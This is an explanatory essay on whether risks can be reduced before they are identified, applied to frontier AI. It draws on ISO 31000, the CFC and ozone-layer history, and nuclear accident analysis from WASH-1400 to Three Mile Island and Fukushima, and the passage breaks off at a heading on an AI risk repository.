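# Can a risk be reduced before anyone has identified it? Unanticipated failures and the limits of risk identification in AI

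## The claim that a risk must be identified before it can be reduced

Risk management is the organised work of deciding what could go wrong in an undertaking and what to do about it. Hospitals, airlines, banks and power companies all practise it, and most follow the same order. They first look for possible harms and record them with their sources and causes, a step called risk identification. They then study each harm, decide which ones need action, and take measures to make those less likely or less severe, which is called mitigation. Developers and regulators of artificial intelligence have adopted this order for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

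Placing identification before mitigation suggests that nobody can mitigate a threat that nobody has identified, which sounds close to a truism. The claim matters more for AI than for a bridge or a pump, because the people who train a general-purpose model do not specify everything it will be able to do, and its users find applications that the developer never planned. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists unknown risks and unprecedented events among those that existing identification methods handle badly. If the claim is true, the only remedy is to identify more risks; otherwise, some of the effort should go into measures that limit harm whatever its cause.

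### The sequence in ISO 31000

The best-known description of the sequence is ISO 31000, a standard first published in 2009 by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It applies to any type of risk in any type of organisation and defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes unexpected benefits as well as harms. Standards Australia and Standards New Zealand republished the first edition as *Risk management* (2009), with only small changes to the introduction.

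Under the 2009 text, an organisation first sets its objectives, the scope of the exercise and the criteria for judging whether a risk is tolerable. It then identifies risks by searching for sources of risk, events, causes and consequences, with the aim of producing a "comprehensive list". Next it analyses how likely each consequence is and how bad it would be, given the controls already in place. It evaluates the risks by comparing these results with the criteria, then decides which risks need treatment and in what order. To treat a risk, the organisation can drop the activity, remove the source of the risk, change its likelihood or consequences, share it with another party through a contract or insurance, or knowingly keep it.

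Ziosi and colleagues apply the same sequence to frontier AI, but they replace ISO's term "treatment" with "mitigation" because they want to count only measures that reduce harm. This excludes insurance, since an insured warehouse is as likely to burn as an uninsured one.

Engineers have several methods for listing risks. In a hazard and operability study, a team applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each parameter of a process, asking how the process could depart from what its designers intended and what would follow. In failure mode and effects analysis, the team divides a system into elements and asks how each could fail, from what cause and with what effect. The team can also use a fishbone diagram to work back from a bad outcome to its possible causes. The results go into a register. These methods work best where the design intent is clear. "No flow" has a definite meaning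 for a cooling pipe, but "more" has hardly any when applied to what a language model does. Ziosi and colleagues write that frontier systems are general-purpose and their parts interact in non-linear ways, which strains techniques that engineers developed for bounded, deterministic systems.

The most official statement of the claim about unidentified risks is in clause 5.4.2 of the 2009 edition. Under that clause, identification must be comprehensive because a risk "not identified at this stage will not be included in further analysis". Taken literally, this means only that the process will leave out an unidentified risk. It leaves open what might happen to the danger itself. The clause's next paragraph loosens the requirement with a request to think broadly about possible outcomes, including those whose origin people cannot yet see. An organisation may therefore list a harm without knowing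 what would cause it.

The second edition omits the sentence. In BSI's *Risk management* (2018), the British publication of ISO 31000:2018, the clause on identification (6.4.2) contains neither the warning about missing risks nor the aim of a comprehensive list. The purpose of the step is now to "find, recognize and describe" risks. The factors to consider include indicators of emerging risks, the limits of what the organisation knows, and the biases and assumptions of the people doing the work. Elsewhere, the standard describes the process as iterative in practice, though often presented as a sequence. The foreword gives little support for reading the omission as a change of view. It lists a greater emphasis on iteration among the main changes, but also a general streamlining of the content, which may be the only reason the sentence was removed.

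ISO is preparing a third edition. Its *Risk management* project page shows a committee draft that will replace the 2018 text, and the Serbian standards institute's copy of the ISO entry gives 1 March 2026 as the closing date for comments. New Zealand's government advice on information security still repeats the old sentence almost word for word. It appears in dns.govt.nz's *Run a workshop with stakeholders*, under a heading about not skipping or skimming the identification step.

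### Three readings of the claim

People can mean quite different things by this claim, and evidence for one meaning tends to make the others seem supported too.

On an administrative reading, the claim means that a risk missing from the list gets no analysis, budget or owner. This is very nearly true by construction. In the 2009 standard, the treatment plan names who is accountable, what resources the work needs and when it will happen, and an organisation writes one only for risks it has analysed and evaluated. The 2018 edition uses the term "risk owners" for the individuals with the authority to manage a risk, and a risk that isn't listed can't have one. Both editions also provide for continued monitoring, and the 2009 text lists "identifying emerging risks" among its purposes, but this helps only if the organisation does the monitoring. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*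 (2025), which assesses AI developers' policies for handling severe risks, warns that without a process for finding new risks, threats may go unnoticed until somebody suffers harm.

On a design reading, the claim is about targeted mitigation, meaning a measure that someone designs against one identified cause of harm, such as a vaccine or a software patch. Nobody can write a patch for a flaw without knowing about the flaw. This too is almost true by definition, but it leaves open how much of the cause a designer has to understand. The history of the ozone layer is relevant to that question.

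On the impossibility reading, which is much stronger, nothing can reduce a risk that nobody has identified. If this were true, a developer worried about unforeseen failures would have no reason to spend money on anything except looking for them.

The impossibility reading does not follow from either of the modest readings. The administrative reading is about where an organisation directs its attention, and the design reading is about a single class of measures. A conclusion about all measures also requires the premise that every mitigation is targeted, which the other side disputes. The alternative to a targeted measure is general protection, which limits harm whatever its cause, such as a barrier, a reserve or the ability to undo a change.

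A little arithmetic makes the gap visible. Write the harm that an organisation can expect in a year as

L = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ

where each term stands for one way in which things could go wrong, p is its probability and h the size of the damage. Suppose that a workshop can catch fire in ten ways, each with a chance of 1 in 100 per year and each causing £100,000 of damage. The expected loss is £10,000 a year. The owner has thought of six of the ten. A better switch for one of the machines removes one term, and he can only buy that switch if the machine is on his list. Sprinklers that halve the damage from any fire act on all ten terms. The expected loss falls to £5,000, and £2,000 of the saving comes from the four fires that never crossed his mind. The water does not depend on his register. Designers of nuclear power stations rely on the same reasoning when they add safety margins and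 physical barriers.

The philosophers Giacomo Zanotti, Daniele Chiffi and Viola Schiaffonati reach a similar point in *AI-Related Risk* (2024) by dividing risk into three parts, a division they borrow from research on natural disasters. The hazard is the source of potential harm, such as a volcanic eruption. Exposure is the people and buildings the hazard could harm, such as those near the volcano. Vulnerability is how badly they would be harmed, which depends on things like shelters and evacuation plans. There is no risk unless all three are present, so reducing any of them lowers the risk. A government that cannot stop a volcano from erupting can still reduce the risk by refusing building permits on its slopes.

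The measures that Zanotti and colleagues propose for general-purpose AI would each reduce the harm from some failures that nobody has described, although they grant that "we cannot intervene to reduce unspecified hazards", such as a misuse of a language model that no one has anticipated. Taken alone, that concession would support the impossibility reading. Regulators can keep language models out of critical settings such as medical diagnosis. Developers can release a system to a limited number of users at first, which limits exposure while they learn how it behaves. Both can give priority to protecting children and older people, who may be easier to deceive. Zanotti and colleagues acknowledge that some risks appear only when very many people use a system, so a small, careful release that goes smoothly may prove little.

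### Four kinds of not knowing

Whether a risk counts as unidentified depends on who is supposed to have identified it. An ordinary household is enough to show the differences.

The family knows that oil in a frying pan can catch fire, so they keep a fire blanket beside the stove. This is a known risk. They also know that they don't know the condition of the wiring behind the walls. This is a known gap in knowledge, which an electrician could close in an afternoon. The manufacturer of their tumble dryer has published a recall notice because lint can ignite near the heating element, but no one in the house has seen it. The dryer is a known but unlisted risk, because someone has described the danger but it isn't on the list that the responsible people work from. Finally, suppose the family's parrot learns to imitate its owner's voice and orders goods through the smart speaker, and that no parrot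 has ever done this before. This is an unanticipated risk, because neither the family nor the speaker's maker had thought of it, and they could not have found it by reading.

The usual vocabulary covers only part of this. *Resilient Radio Access Networks* (2025), a paper on mobile phone networks, uses the terms that former US Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld made popular: known unknowns, the things we know we do not know, and unknown unknowns, the things we do not know we do not know. The wiring is a known unknown and the parrot an unknown unknown. The dryer has no obvious place, because Rumsfeld's "we" does not distinguish between what different people know. That is a serious omission in an organisation of any size, or in a research field with thousands of papers a year, because one engineer may never have heard of what another has published.

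Economists draw a related distinction, which *Dark Speculation* (2025) applies to the analysis of risks from frontier AI. In Frank Knight's 1921 account, uncertainty means that people can list the possible events but cannot attach probabilities to them. Under what John Kay and Mervyn King called radical uncertainty in 2020, people cannot even conceive of all the relevant events. The paper holds that frontier AI involves both. The family with the old wiring is roughly in Knight's position, since it can name the outcomes (sound, worn, dangerous) but doesn't know their odds. In the parrot case, nobody could estimate the odds because nobody had thought of the outcome.

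These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. An inspection closes a known gap. A known but unlisted risk mostly takes routine work: reading, asking outsiders and keeping the register up to date. Neither remedy works for an unanticipated risk. That calls for searching without a list, as in open-ended red teaming, where testers look for harmful behaviour without being confined to set categories, and for having general protections in place when the search fails. The family's right to return unwanted goods, or a spending limit on the account, caps the damage from the parrot even though no one anticipated it.

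Sorting risks after a failure is also harder than it looks. Someone can often produce an old paper or memo that seems to describe what went wrong, and a risk that looked unanticipated is then reclassified as unlisted. Sometimes that is right, but sometimes the memo was one vague warning among hundreds and stands out only in hindsight. The classification depends on who knew what, how specifically, and when.

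### Does every protection presuppose an identified risk?

A defender of the impossibility reading can accept the examples of the sprinklers and the spending limit and still hold that a risk must be identified before it can be reduced. Someone installed the sprinklers because they had identified the risk of fire, and someone set the limit because they had identified the risk of losing money. Likewise, people make backups because they have data worth keeping, and they put lifeboats on ships because they know passengers can drown. On this view, every general protection depends on someone having first identified at least an asset to protect or a type of consequence to avoid.

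The claim has some merit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) recommends societal resilience, the ability of a society to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks, partly because some risks emerge only in new settings beyond any developer's control. This is an argument for general protection, but the report pairs its examples with particular dangers: screening of DNA orders for AI-enabled biological risks, response protocols for AI-assisted cyberattacks, media literacy for harms from AI-generated content, and human oversight for problems of reliability and control. Even people who want protection against surprises seem to name a particular harm when they specify what to build. Zanotti and colleagues do the same when they advise keeping language models out of diagnosis, on the grounds that the models still make things up and a wrong diagnosis can be fatal.

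The defence makes the word "identified" too broad for the claim to be useful. The claim had practical force because it gave organisations a reason to spend their next hour or pound on finding and listing specific threats. If it is enough to have noticed that buildings burn and that people value their money, then practically every organisation has already identified practically every risk, including the parrot, and the claim is no longer a reason to spend an extra hour on the register rather than on the backups. The defender has to choose between this loose sense, in which the claim is true but doesn't help an organisation decide what to do, and a stricter sense, in which identifying a risk means describing how the harm would come about and the sprinklers are a counterexample.

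That reply is largely right, but people sometimes don't know even the asset at risk or the type of consequence. Sprinklers are no use against a flood, and a family that never considered flooding will have nothing in the house that helps. If nobody realises that something can be damaged, nobody builds even general protection for it. The relaxed claim is still informative in those cases, which may include some of the worst.

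A more practical defence concedes that a general protection can reduce risks nobody has thought of, but holds that without identification no one can tell whether it covers a given danger or how much to spend on it. If sprinklers cost the workshop owner £4,000 a year, they are worth buying, since they save £5,000. But he can count only the six fires on his list, for which the saving is £3,000, so he turns them down. He could also make the opposite mistake and pay for a system that doesn't reach the one dangerous corner of the building.

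Published assessments of AI support this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes incident response and resilience as necessary, particularly where prevention is hard, and identifies the difficulty of preparing for unknown future incidents as their chief challenge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current resilience efforts as "uneven and largely untested". Part of the reason is surely that a test needs a scenario, and writing one involves some identification of risk. Protections can also cause harm. Both editions of ISO 31000 warn that treating a risk may introduce new ones, and when a measure isn't aimed at a particular risk, the people responsible for it have few clues about which new ones to expect.

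Planners can still make the spending decision without agreed probabilities, using methods for what analysts call deep uncertainty. One of these, robust decision making, tests each option against many plausible futures and judges it by several measures of success, to show which options work across the range. Ziosi and colleagues mention that it is common in climate and disaster planning, but add that the suitability of such methods for frontier AI is largely untested. Almost any organisation can also run a cruder check. It can take some dangers that other organisations know about but its own list omits, and see whether its existing protections would have caught them.

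*Resilient Radio Access Networks* argues that because unknown unknowns exist, resilience strategies that rely mainly on a list of damaging events are "unlikely to succeed". The sources of surprise it names include human mistakes (among them design oversights), natural disasters, political instability, deliberate attacks and phenomena unknown to science. This judgement is about communication networks, and it would be rash to apply it to AI unchanged, but it does show the limit of the practical defence. Difficulty in pricing a protection is a good reason to keep looking for risks. It doesn't justify spending the whole budget on looking, because an owner who buys only what his list can justify stays unprotected against the other four fires.

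### Chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer

The damage that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) did to the ozone layer is probably the best single case for persuading a sceptic that a risk must be identified before it can be reduced.

Refrigerators in the 1920s used ammonia, methyl chloride or sulphur dioxide, which are poisonous, flammable or both, and leaks killed people. CFCs solved that problem. In 1930 Thomas Midgley, an engineer working for General Motors, demonstrated the new refrigerant to American chemists by inhaling the gas and blowing out a candle with it, which showed that it was neither poisonous nor flammable. Manufacturers sold CFCs as safe, and by the standards of the day they were right, because the compounds avoided the hazards the industry recognised, including poisoning and fire. Over the next four decades CFCs spread from refrigerators to air conditioning, foams, solvents and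 spray cans.

CFCs were safe indoors because they are so inert, but this also made them dangerous. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift upwards for years until they reach the stratosphere, where a thin layer of ozone absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock detected one of the compounds in the air over the Atlantic, far from any factory, and saw no conceivable hazard in its presence. His measurement was sound, and the crucial fact that the gas was accumulating had been published, but nobody had yet asked where it would end up.

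Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked in 1973 and published their answer in *Nature* in 1974. High in the stratosphere, ultraviolet light splits a chlorine atom off the CFC molecule. The atom then reacts with ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction releases the chlorine unchanged, so a single atom can repeat the cycle and destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The loss would appear slowly, and it would continue long after emissions stopped because the compounds last for decades.

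The history of CFCs clearly illustrates the administrative reading. For more than forty years, no government restricted them to protect the ozone layer, no company set money aside for the problem, and no official was assigned to monitor it. Cost and lobbying slowed action after 1974, when producers fought the theory hard, but they cannot explain the earlier inaction, when there was no theory to fight. After the hazard was identified, regulation came fairly quickly. The United States banned most uses in spray cans in 1978, based on a chemical argument and before anyone had measured a clear loss of ozone.

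The discovery of the ozone hole fits the claim less neatly. Calculations in the years after the warning pointed to a gradual thinning of the ozone layer across the globe, greatest at high altitude. In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone values over their station at Halley Bay had dropped by roughly a third or more since the 1970s. The station had routinely measured ozone since the 1950s, long before anyone suspected CFCs. The hazard had been known for eleven years, but nobody had forecast this failure mode, a deep seasonal hole over one continent.

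Researchers disagreed about the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole. Some proposed that chlorine was reacting on the surfaces of ice clouds in the polar winter, others that air circulation had shifted, and others that the solar cycle had produced extra nitrogen compounds. In August and September 1987, an expedition flew aircraft carrying instruments from southern Chile into the hole to investigate. On 16 September, while the flights were continuing, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halving their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century. The expedition's first findings, which pointed strongly to chlorine, came out about two weeks later.

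So the negotiators had identified a source and a type of harm, and had a credible general theory linking the two, but they had no settled explanation for the most alarming damage. A treaty could limit the source without one. The design reading therefore holds only in a weaker form. A targeted measure requires some knowledge of the cause, but that knowledge can fall well short of explaining the mechanism.

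People could have reduced the harm before 1974, even though nobody had yet identified it. Chlorine that never reaches the stratosphere does not damage the ozone layer, whatever the reason it stayed on the ground. Tighter seals on refrigerators, fitted to save money on refills, would have protected some of the layer in 1950 without anyone knowing it. No country required chemists to trace where a long-lasting compound goes before industry released it by the hundred thousand tonnes. Such a rule might have protected a good deal more of the layer, and it would not have required anyone to suspect a threat to ozone.

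## Nuclear power: accidents missing from the analysis, and barriers that worked anyway

Engineers calculated the odds of a meltdown before any large commercial reactor had melted down. They did this by working out how failures of valves, pumps and people could lead to one, so the calculation left out any failure that nobody had thought of. They also surrounded each reactor with barriers meant to hold even if the analysis was wrong. The accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011 tested both the analysis and the barriers.

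### How engineers list failures

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and hazard and operability studies (HAZOP) go through a plant piece by piece. One such piece is a relief valve, which opens to let out steam when the pressure gets too high. In an FMEA, engineers use a table to list the ways the valve could fail. It may fail to open, so the pressure keeps rising, or fail to close again, so the reactor loses coolant. For each failure, they record the likely causes, how an operator would notice and how bad the result would be. In a HAZOP, they would apply guidewords such as "less" and "reverse" to the flow in the pipe leading to the valve.

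Both methods are good at finding single faults, but an accident in a well-protected plant usually takes several faults at once. Engineers use event trees and fault trees to study these combinations. An event tree starts from one event, such as a broken pipe, and follows it forward through each safety system that might or might not work. A fault tree starts from the bad outcome and works backwards to its causes. Its branches meet at "and" gates, where all the faults below must occur together, and at "or" gates, where any one of them is enough. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, point out that a real reactor may have billions of paths through such a diagram. All of these methods limit the analysis to a portion small enough to study.

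A small fault tree with invented numbers shows how the sums work. A plant loses its cooling if the electricity grid fails and neither of two backup generators starts, or if the main cooling pipe breaks. The grid has a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a year, each generator has a 3 in 100 chance of not starting, and the pipe has a 1 in 100,000 chance of breaking. Probabilities multiply at an "and" gate if the faults are independent, and at an "or" gate they add, near enough, when they are small:

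0.1 × 0.03 × 0.03 + 0.00001 = 0.0001

The analysts estimated that the plant would lose cooling once in 10,000 years on average. They did not consider that the river could flood the basement where both generators stand. Each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flood that cuts the grid connection and disables both generators. Adding that branch to their tree raises the annual probability of losing cooling to 0.0011, or about 1 in 900, which is eleven times what they reported even though every figure they used was correct.

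The missing branch also distorts the owner's choice of safety equipment. Suppose he can afford either a third generator in the basement or a portable pump on a nearby hill. The pump restores cooling half the time, whatever caused the loss.

| | Yearly risk on the tree | Actual yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Plant as built | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 900 |
| With a third generator in the basement | about 1 in 79,000 | about 1 in 990 |
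| With a portable pump on the hill | 1 in 20,000 | about 1 in 1,800 |

On the tree, the generator looks like much the better purchase. In reality it does almost nothing, and the pump halves the risk.

### The Reactor Safety Study and the completeness problem

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, set out to calculate the risk from a whole reactor in this way. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* quotes a regulator there named Hanauer, who wondered whether they dared attempt it "till we really know how". Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed the work, which took three years and cost about four million dollars.

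The result was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400. Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt, in which fuel melts for lack of cooling, at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. They estimated an individual's yearly chance of dying in an accident at any of 100 plants as 1 in 5 billion, compared with 1 in 4,000 for dying in a motor vehicle accident. They said their probabilities for nuclear accidents might be too high or too low by a factor of five.

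Congressional critics doubted the figures, and in 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the regulatory work, appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis, including past critics and defenders of the study. Lewis and colleagues considered the trees sound and wanted the NRC to use them more. They could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, but they were certain that its stated uncertainty was far too small. Interviewed for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right and that nobody could measure whether they were.

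They criticized a calculation of the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which shut down the nuclear reaction, would all fail. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, all three rods fail once in a trillion attempts, but if one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables all the rods, all three fail once in a million.

Rasmussen's team took the geometric mean of the two results, which was one in a billion. An ordinary average would have been about one in two million, 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". The answer depended almost entirely on how much weight the analysts gave to a shared cause they could not specify.

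The reviewers held that it is "conceptually impossible" to construct trees that are complete in a mathematical sense. This is the completeness problem, in which no one can show that a list of risks leaves nothing out. The reviewers wrote that analysts need only show with reasonable assurance that the omissions are small, and some of them thought experience offered a rough check. American reactors had run for several hundred reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) without a core melt. These members reasoned that if the study had missed important accident sequences, their early stages should have started to appear as minor incidents, and none had, with the possible exception of a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. They inferred that the missing sequences might multiply the risk by a small factor, but not by ten. Others had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn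 up, and the physicist Frank von Hippel doubted that anyone could reach such confidence about so complex a machine.

The check is reasonable for faults that give frequent small warnings, but much weaker for rare outside events, such as a great flood, which may give none. The reviewers were also unconvinced by the study's conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the risk.

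In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary. The electricity industry's research institute defended the study. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concludes that the study understated risk by less than a factor of four at most, and probably overstated it. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), which campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, objects that plant risk assessments assume that ageing does no damage and that reactor vessels cannot fail. Analysts chose to make these assumptions, so being better at imagining failures would not have closed the gaps.

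The list did help reduce risk, as defenders of targeted mitigation describe. While drawing the trees, Rasmussen's team found that a check valve problem was the largest contributor to core-melt risk in one type of reactor, and by 1978 the affected plants had dealt with it.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, pressure rose in the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and a relief valve opened, as it should. It then failed to close. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took this to mean it was shut. Coolant escaped for more than two hours. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100 because they feared the system was filling completely with water. Much of the core was uncovered and severely damaged. The President's Commission on the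 Accident at Three Mile Island found that, even with the valve stuck open, the core would not have been damaged if the operators had not reduced the flow from the pumps.

Rasmussen's team had analysed this kind of accident and found that small leaks were much more likely than the large pipe breaks on which regulators concentrated, and could have the same consequences. According to the commission, the team's figures implied that the country should have expected such an accident within the 400 reactor-years it had already accumulated. Less than seven months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect the team's findings on small leaks and human error.

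The same type of valve had already stuck open in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, and operators there also interfered with the emergency pumps. The reactor was running at 9 per cent power, and someone closed a second valve after about 20 minutes, so no serious harm followed. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned in an internal memorandum that at full power the core might well have been uncovered and the fuel damaged. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority and an NRC official raised related concerns. Nobody passed the correct instructions on to the companies running the plants.

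This risk was known but unlisted, and that classification does not depend on hindsight. The warnings had described both the fault and the mistake operators were likely to make. But the relevant list, the emergency procedure in the control room, did not include the risk that a stuck relief valve would drain the reactor unless the operators closed the valve behind it.

The hydrogen was closer to a surprise. Hot zirconium, the metal around the fuel, reacts with steam to produce hydrogen. During licensing, the utility had maintained that hydrogen would take weeks to reach significant levels in the containment building after a large pipe break, and the NRC had agreed. At Three Mile Island, enough accumulated within ten hours to burn and raise the pressure in the building by 28 pounds per square inch. The building held. Engineers had designed it to withstand the steam from a large pipe break, at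 roughly twice that pressure.

On 1 April the water in the building contained 10.6 million curies of radioactive iodine. Over the month after the accident, between 13 and 17 curies escaped to the environment, with no detectable long-lived caesium or strontium. Some radioactive gas bypassed the barrier through pipes to a neighbouring building, where earlier misuse had partly exhausted the filters.

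The containment is good evidence against the claim that a risk cannot be reduced before anyone has identified it, but the evidence is limited because the designers had identified high pressure as a danger. They had not foreseen this source of pressure on this timescale, and they did not need to, because concrete and steel resist a given pressure whether it comes from steam or burning gas.

### Fukushima Daiichi

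The original designers of Fukushima Daiichi, on Japan's Pacific coast, allowed for a tsunami of 3.1 metres. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002. That year, a government earthquake panel concluded that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could occur anywhere along the offshore trench. When TEPCO's engineers applied this assumption in 2008, they calculated a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres at the site. Managers doubted the assumption, asked the civil engineers' professional society to examine it, and built no new defences in the meantime.

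On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and the emergency generators started. Less than an hour later the tsunami flooded the area around units 1 to 4, four of the plant's six reactors. The water reached about 14 or 15 metres above sea level, and the ground there was at 10 metres. It disabled generators, switchgear and some of the batteries, and three cores melted. The accident closely resembles the flooded basement in the invented example, except that people inside the company had already identified the missing branch. Japanese courts have disagreed about whether the 2008 estimate was firm enough to oblige managers to act, so not every unheeded calculation should count as knowledge of a risk.

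The containments at Fukushima did much worse than the one at Three Mile Island, where operators restored cooling within a day. Fukushima lost cooling for far longer, and heat and pressure damaged the containments. Hydrogen leaked into the surrounding reactor buildings and exploded. A containment works against many causes of an accident, but only if someone can eventually remove the heat.

Some protections did work. One emergency generator at unit 6 was air-cooled, so it did not need the seawater pumps that the wave destroyed, and it kept supplying power to units 5 and 6. At Onagawa, further north, another company had built its plant 14.8 metres above the sea, although its survey at the time suggested a tsunami of about 3 metres. The wave there reached about 13 metres, and the reactors shut down safely. Those who argued for the extra height had past tsunamis in mind, but the margin covered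 a wave far higher than the survey had suggested.

### Defence in depth and portable pumps

Nuclear engineers call their approach to safety defence in depth. They place several barriers between the radioactive material and the public: the ceramic fuel, its metal cladding, the steel vessel and pipes, and the containment. They also plan successive measures, from preventing faults to controlling accidents and, if everything else fails, evacuating people nearby. Each layer is there partly in case the designers misjudged the one before it.

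The layers multiply safety only if they fail independently. At Fukushima many of them needed electricity, and one wave removed nearly all of it.

In March 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission applied this lesson by ordering plant operators to prepare for external events worse than those their plants were designed to withstand. The industry responded with a programme called FLEX. Its planners assume that a site has lost alternating-current power and normal access to cooling water, whatever the cause. Staff first rely on installed equipment such as batteries and steam-driven pumps, then connect portable pumps and generators stored on site, and finally call for more equipment from national depots in Memphis and Phoenix.

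Under FLEX, the American nuclear industry bought backup equipment to use whatever causes a plant to lose power and cooling. This approach still depends on identifying risks in two ways. Someone first had to recognise loss of power and cooling as the condition to guard against. The equipment also has to survive whatever caused the loss, so each plant protects its stores against a list of earthquakes, floods, storms and extreme temperatures. A hazard missing from that list could disable both the reactor and the backup equipment. No American plant has faced a disaster like Fukushima since FLEX was introduced, so the evidence for it comes mainly from exercises and analysis.

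### Why margins may cover hazards that nobody listed

Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, collected 24 principles from the engineering literature and sorted them into four groups:

- **Inherently safe design** removes a hazard instead of containing it, for instance by replacing a flammable material with a fireproof one.
- **Safety reserves** make a structure stronger than the expected load requires.
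- **Safe fail** means that a system which breaks down does so harmlessly, like a train that stops when the driver lets go of the handle.
- **Procedural safeguards** include training, maintenance and incident reporting.

They argue that these methods make more sense when risk, where the probabilities are known, is distinguished from uncertainty, where they are not. In *Safe Design*, Hansson (2006) includes under uncertainty cases where even the possible outcomes are unknown. A bridge built with a safety factor of two can carry twice its greatest expected load. Standard accounts of structural engineering list five things this reserve is meant to compensate for, including unknown failure mechanisms. The list also includes human error, such as mistakes in the design itself, and a calculation cannot easily correct for the chance that it is wrong.

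Hansson asks the reader to imagine a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The analysis shows that lifeboats would cost over a billion dollars per life saved. He thinks a good engineer should install them anyway, because the analysis may be mistaken. The arithmetic supports him. If the calculated chance of sinking is 1 in 10 million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysts missed something that makes it 1 in 100, the missed possibility alone contributes 1 in 100,000, a hundred times the calculated figure. The argument does not show how many lifeboats to buy or when to stop adding barriers.

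Each group of principles also fails to cover some hazards. Chlorofluorocarbons were an inherently safer choice by the standards of 1930, but they brought a hazard nobody had considered. Hansson notes that a safety factor typically protects against a particular mechanism, so extra strength against bending may not protect against corrosion. Safe fail requires designers to know which state is safe. At Fukushima's unit 1, the loss of battery power triggered a command to close valves on an emergency cooling system, because the designers had treated a lost signal as a possible sign of a broken pipe. Closing the valves would have been right for a leak, but in a blackout it cut off cooling the reactor needed.

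### Perrow's objection and Leveson's reply

The sociologist Charles Perrow drew a more pessimistic lesson from Three Mile Island in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that a system's parts affect one another in ways that designers and operators cannot follow. If the system is also tightly coupled, one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Perrow argued that extra safety devices can make matters worse because each one adds new interactions.

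Fermi 1, an experimental reactor near Detroit, is one of his better examples. Its designers added zirconium plates at the bottom of the vessel as a late safety measure. In 1966 a plate came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Safety devices also contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island. The valve that stuck was one, and more than 100 alarms sounded early on, with no way for the operators to silence the unimportant ones. Barriers can also change how people behave. Hansson cites drivers who went faster or braked later in cars with better brakes.

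Perrow's objection is strongest against devices connected to the working plant. A thick building or a pump in a shed has far fewer ways to disturb a reactor, although the pump can still cause trouble once a tired crew connects it. The objection is therefore a reason to prefer simple, separate barriers, but only a weak reason to go without them. Perrow's theory also gives too little weight to people who rescue a system by improvising. Lewis and colleagues saw this adaptability at Browns Ferry, and counted the study's inability to quantify it as a major reason its estimates might be too pessimistic.

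Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shares Perrow's worry about complexity but rejects his fatalism. She thinks he focuses too much on redundancy, the use of spare components, and so confuses reliability with safety. A system can do something dangerous even when every component works as specified. Analysts using her alternative, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), start with the losses people want to avoid and the system states that could lead to them. They turn these into constraints the system must satisfy, then work out who or what enforces each constraint and how that control could fail.

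At Three Mile Island, one constraint would have been that water must cover the core. An analyst could then ask what would happen if operators reduced the emergency flow while the core was losing water, and how they would know it was losing water. The operators had no gauge that directly measured the water level in the reactor vessel. An analyst could find this weakness without predicting which valve would stick, and the remedy, a better gauge, helps with leaks from any source.

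STPA reduces the completeness problem but does not remove it, because analysts still have to name the losses and understand the controls. A chemist in 1930 who listed poisoning, fire and explosion as the losses to prevent would have approved chlorofluorocarbons, because damage to the ozone layer was not on the list.

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, suspect that fault trees and event trees are too simple on their own to give deep insight into catastrophic risks from AI, which involve economic and political interactions as well as broken components. They encourage developers to use STPA, though they recommend several other techniques more strongly. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers and researchers have so far made only limited use of system safety methods for frontier AI. Many existing efforts to identify AI risks begin with a catalogue instead.

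## Catalogues of AI risks and estimates of what they leave out

Anyone listing the risks of an AI system can start from dozens of published lists, which differ a good deal in what they include. Researchers have collected many of these lists in one database, so readers can now see how much a typical list omits compared with the rest. Estimating what they all omit is harder, but biologists and software testers have long used statistical methods for problems of this kind.

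### How researchers at MIT built their repository

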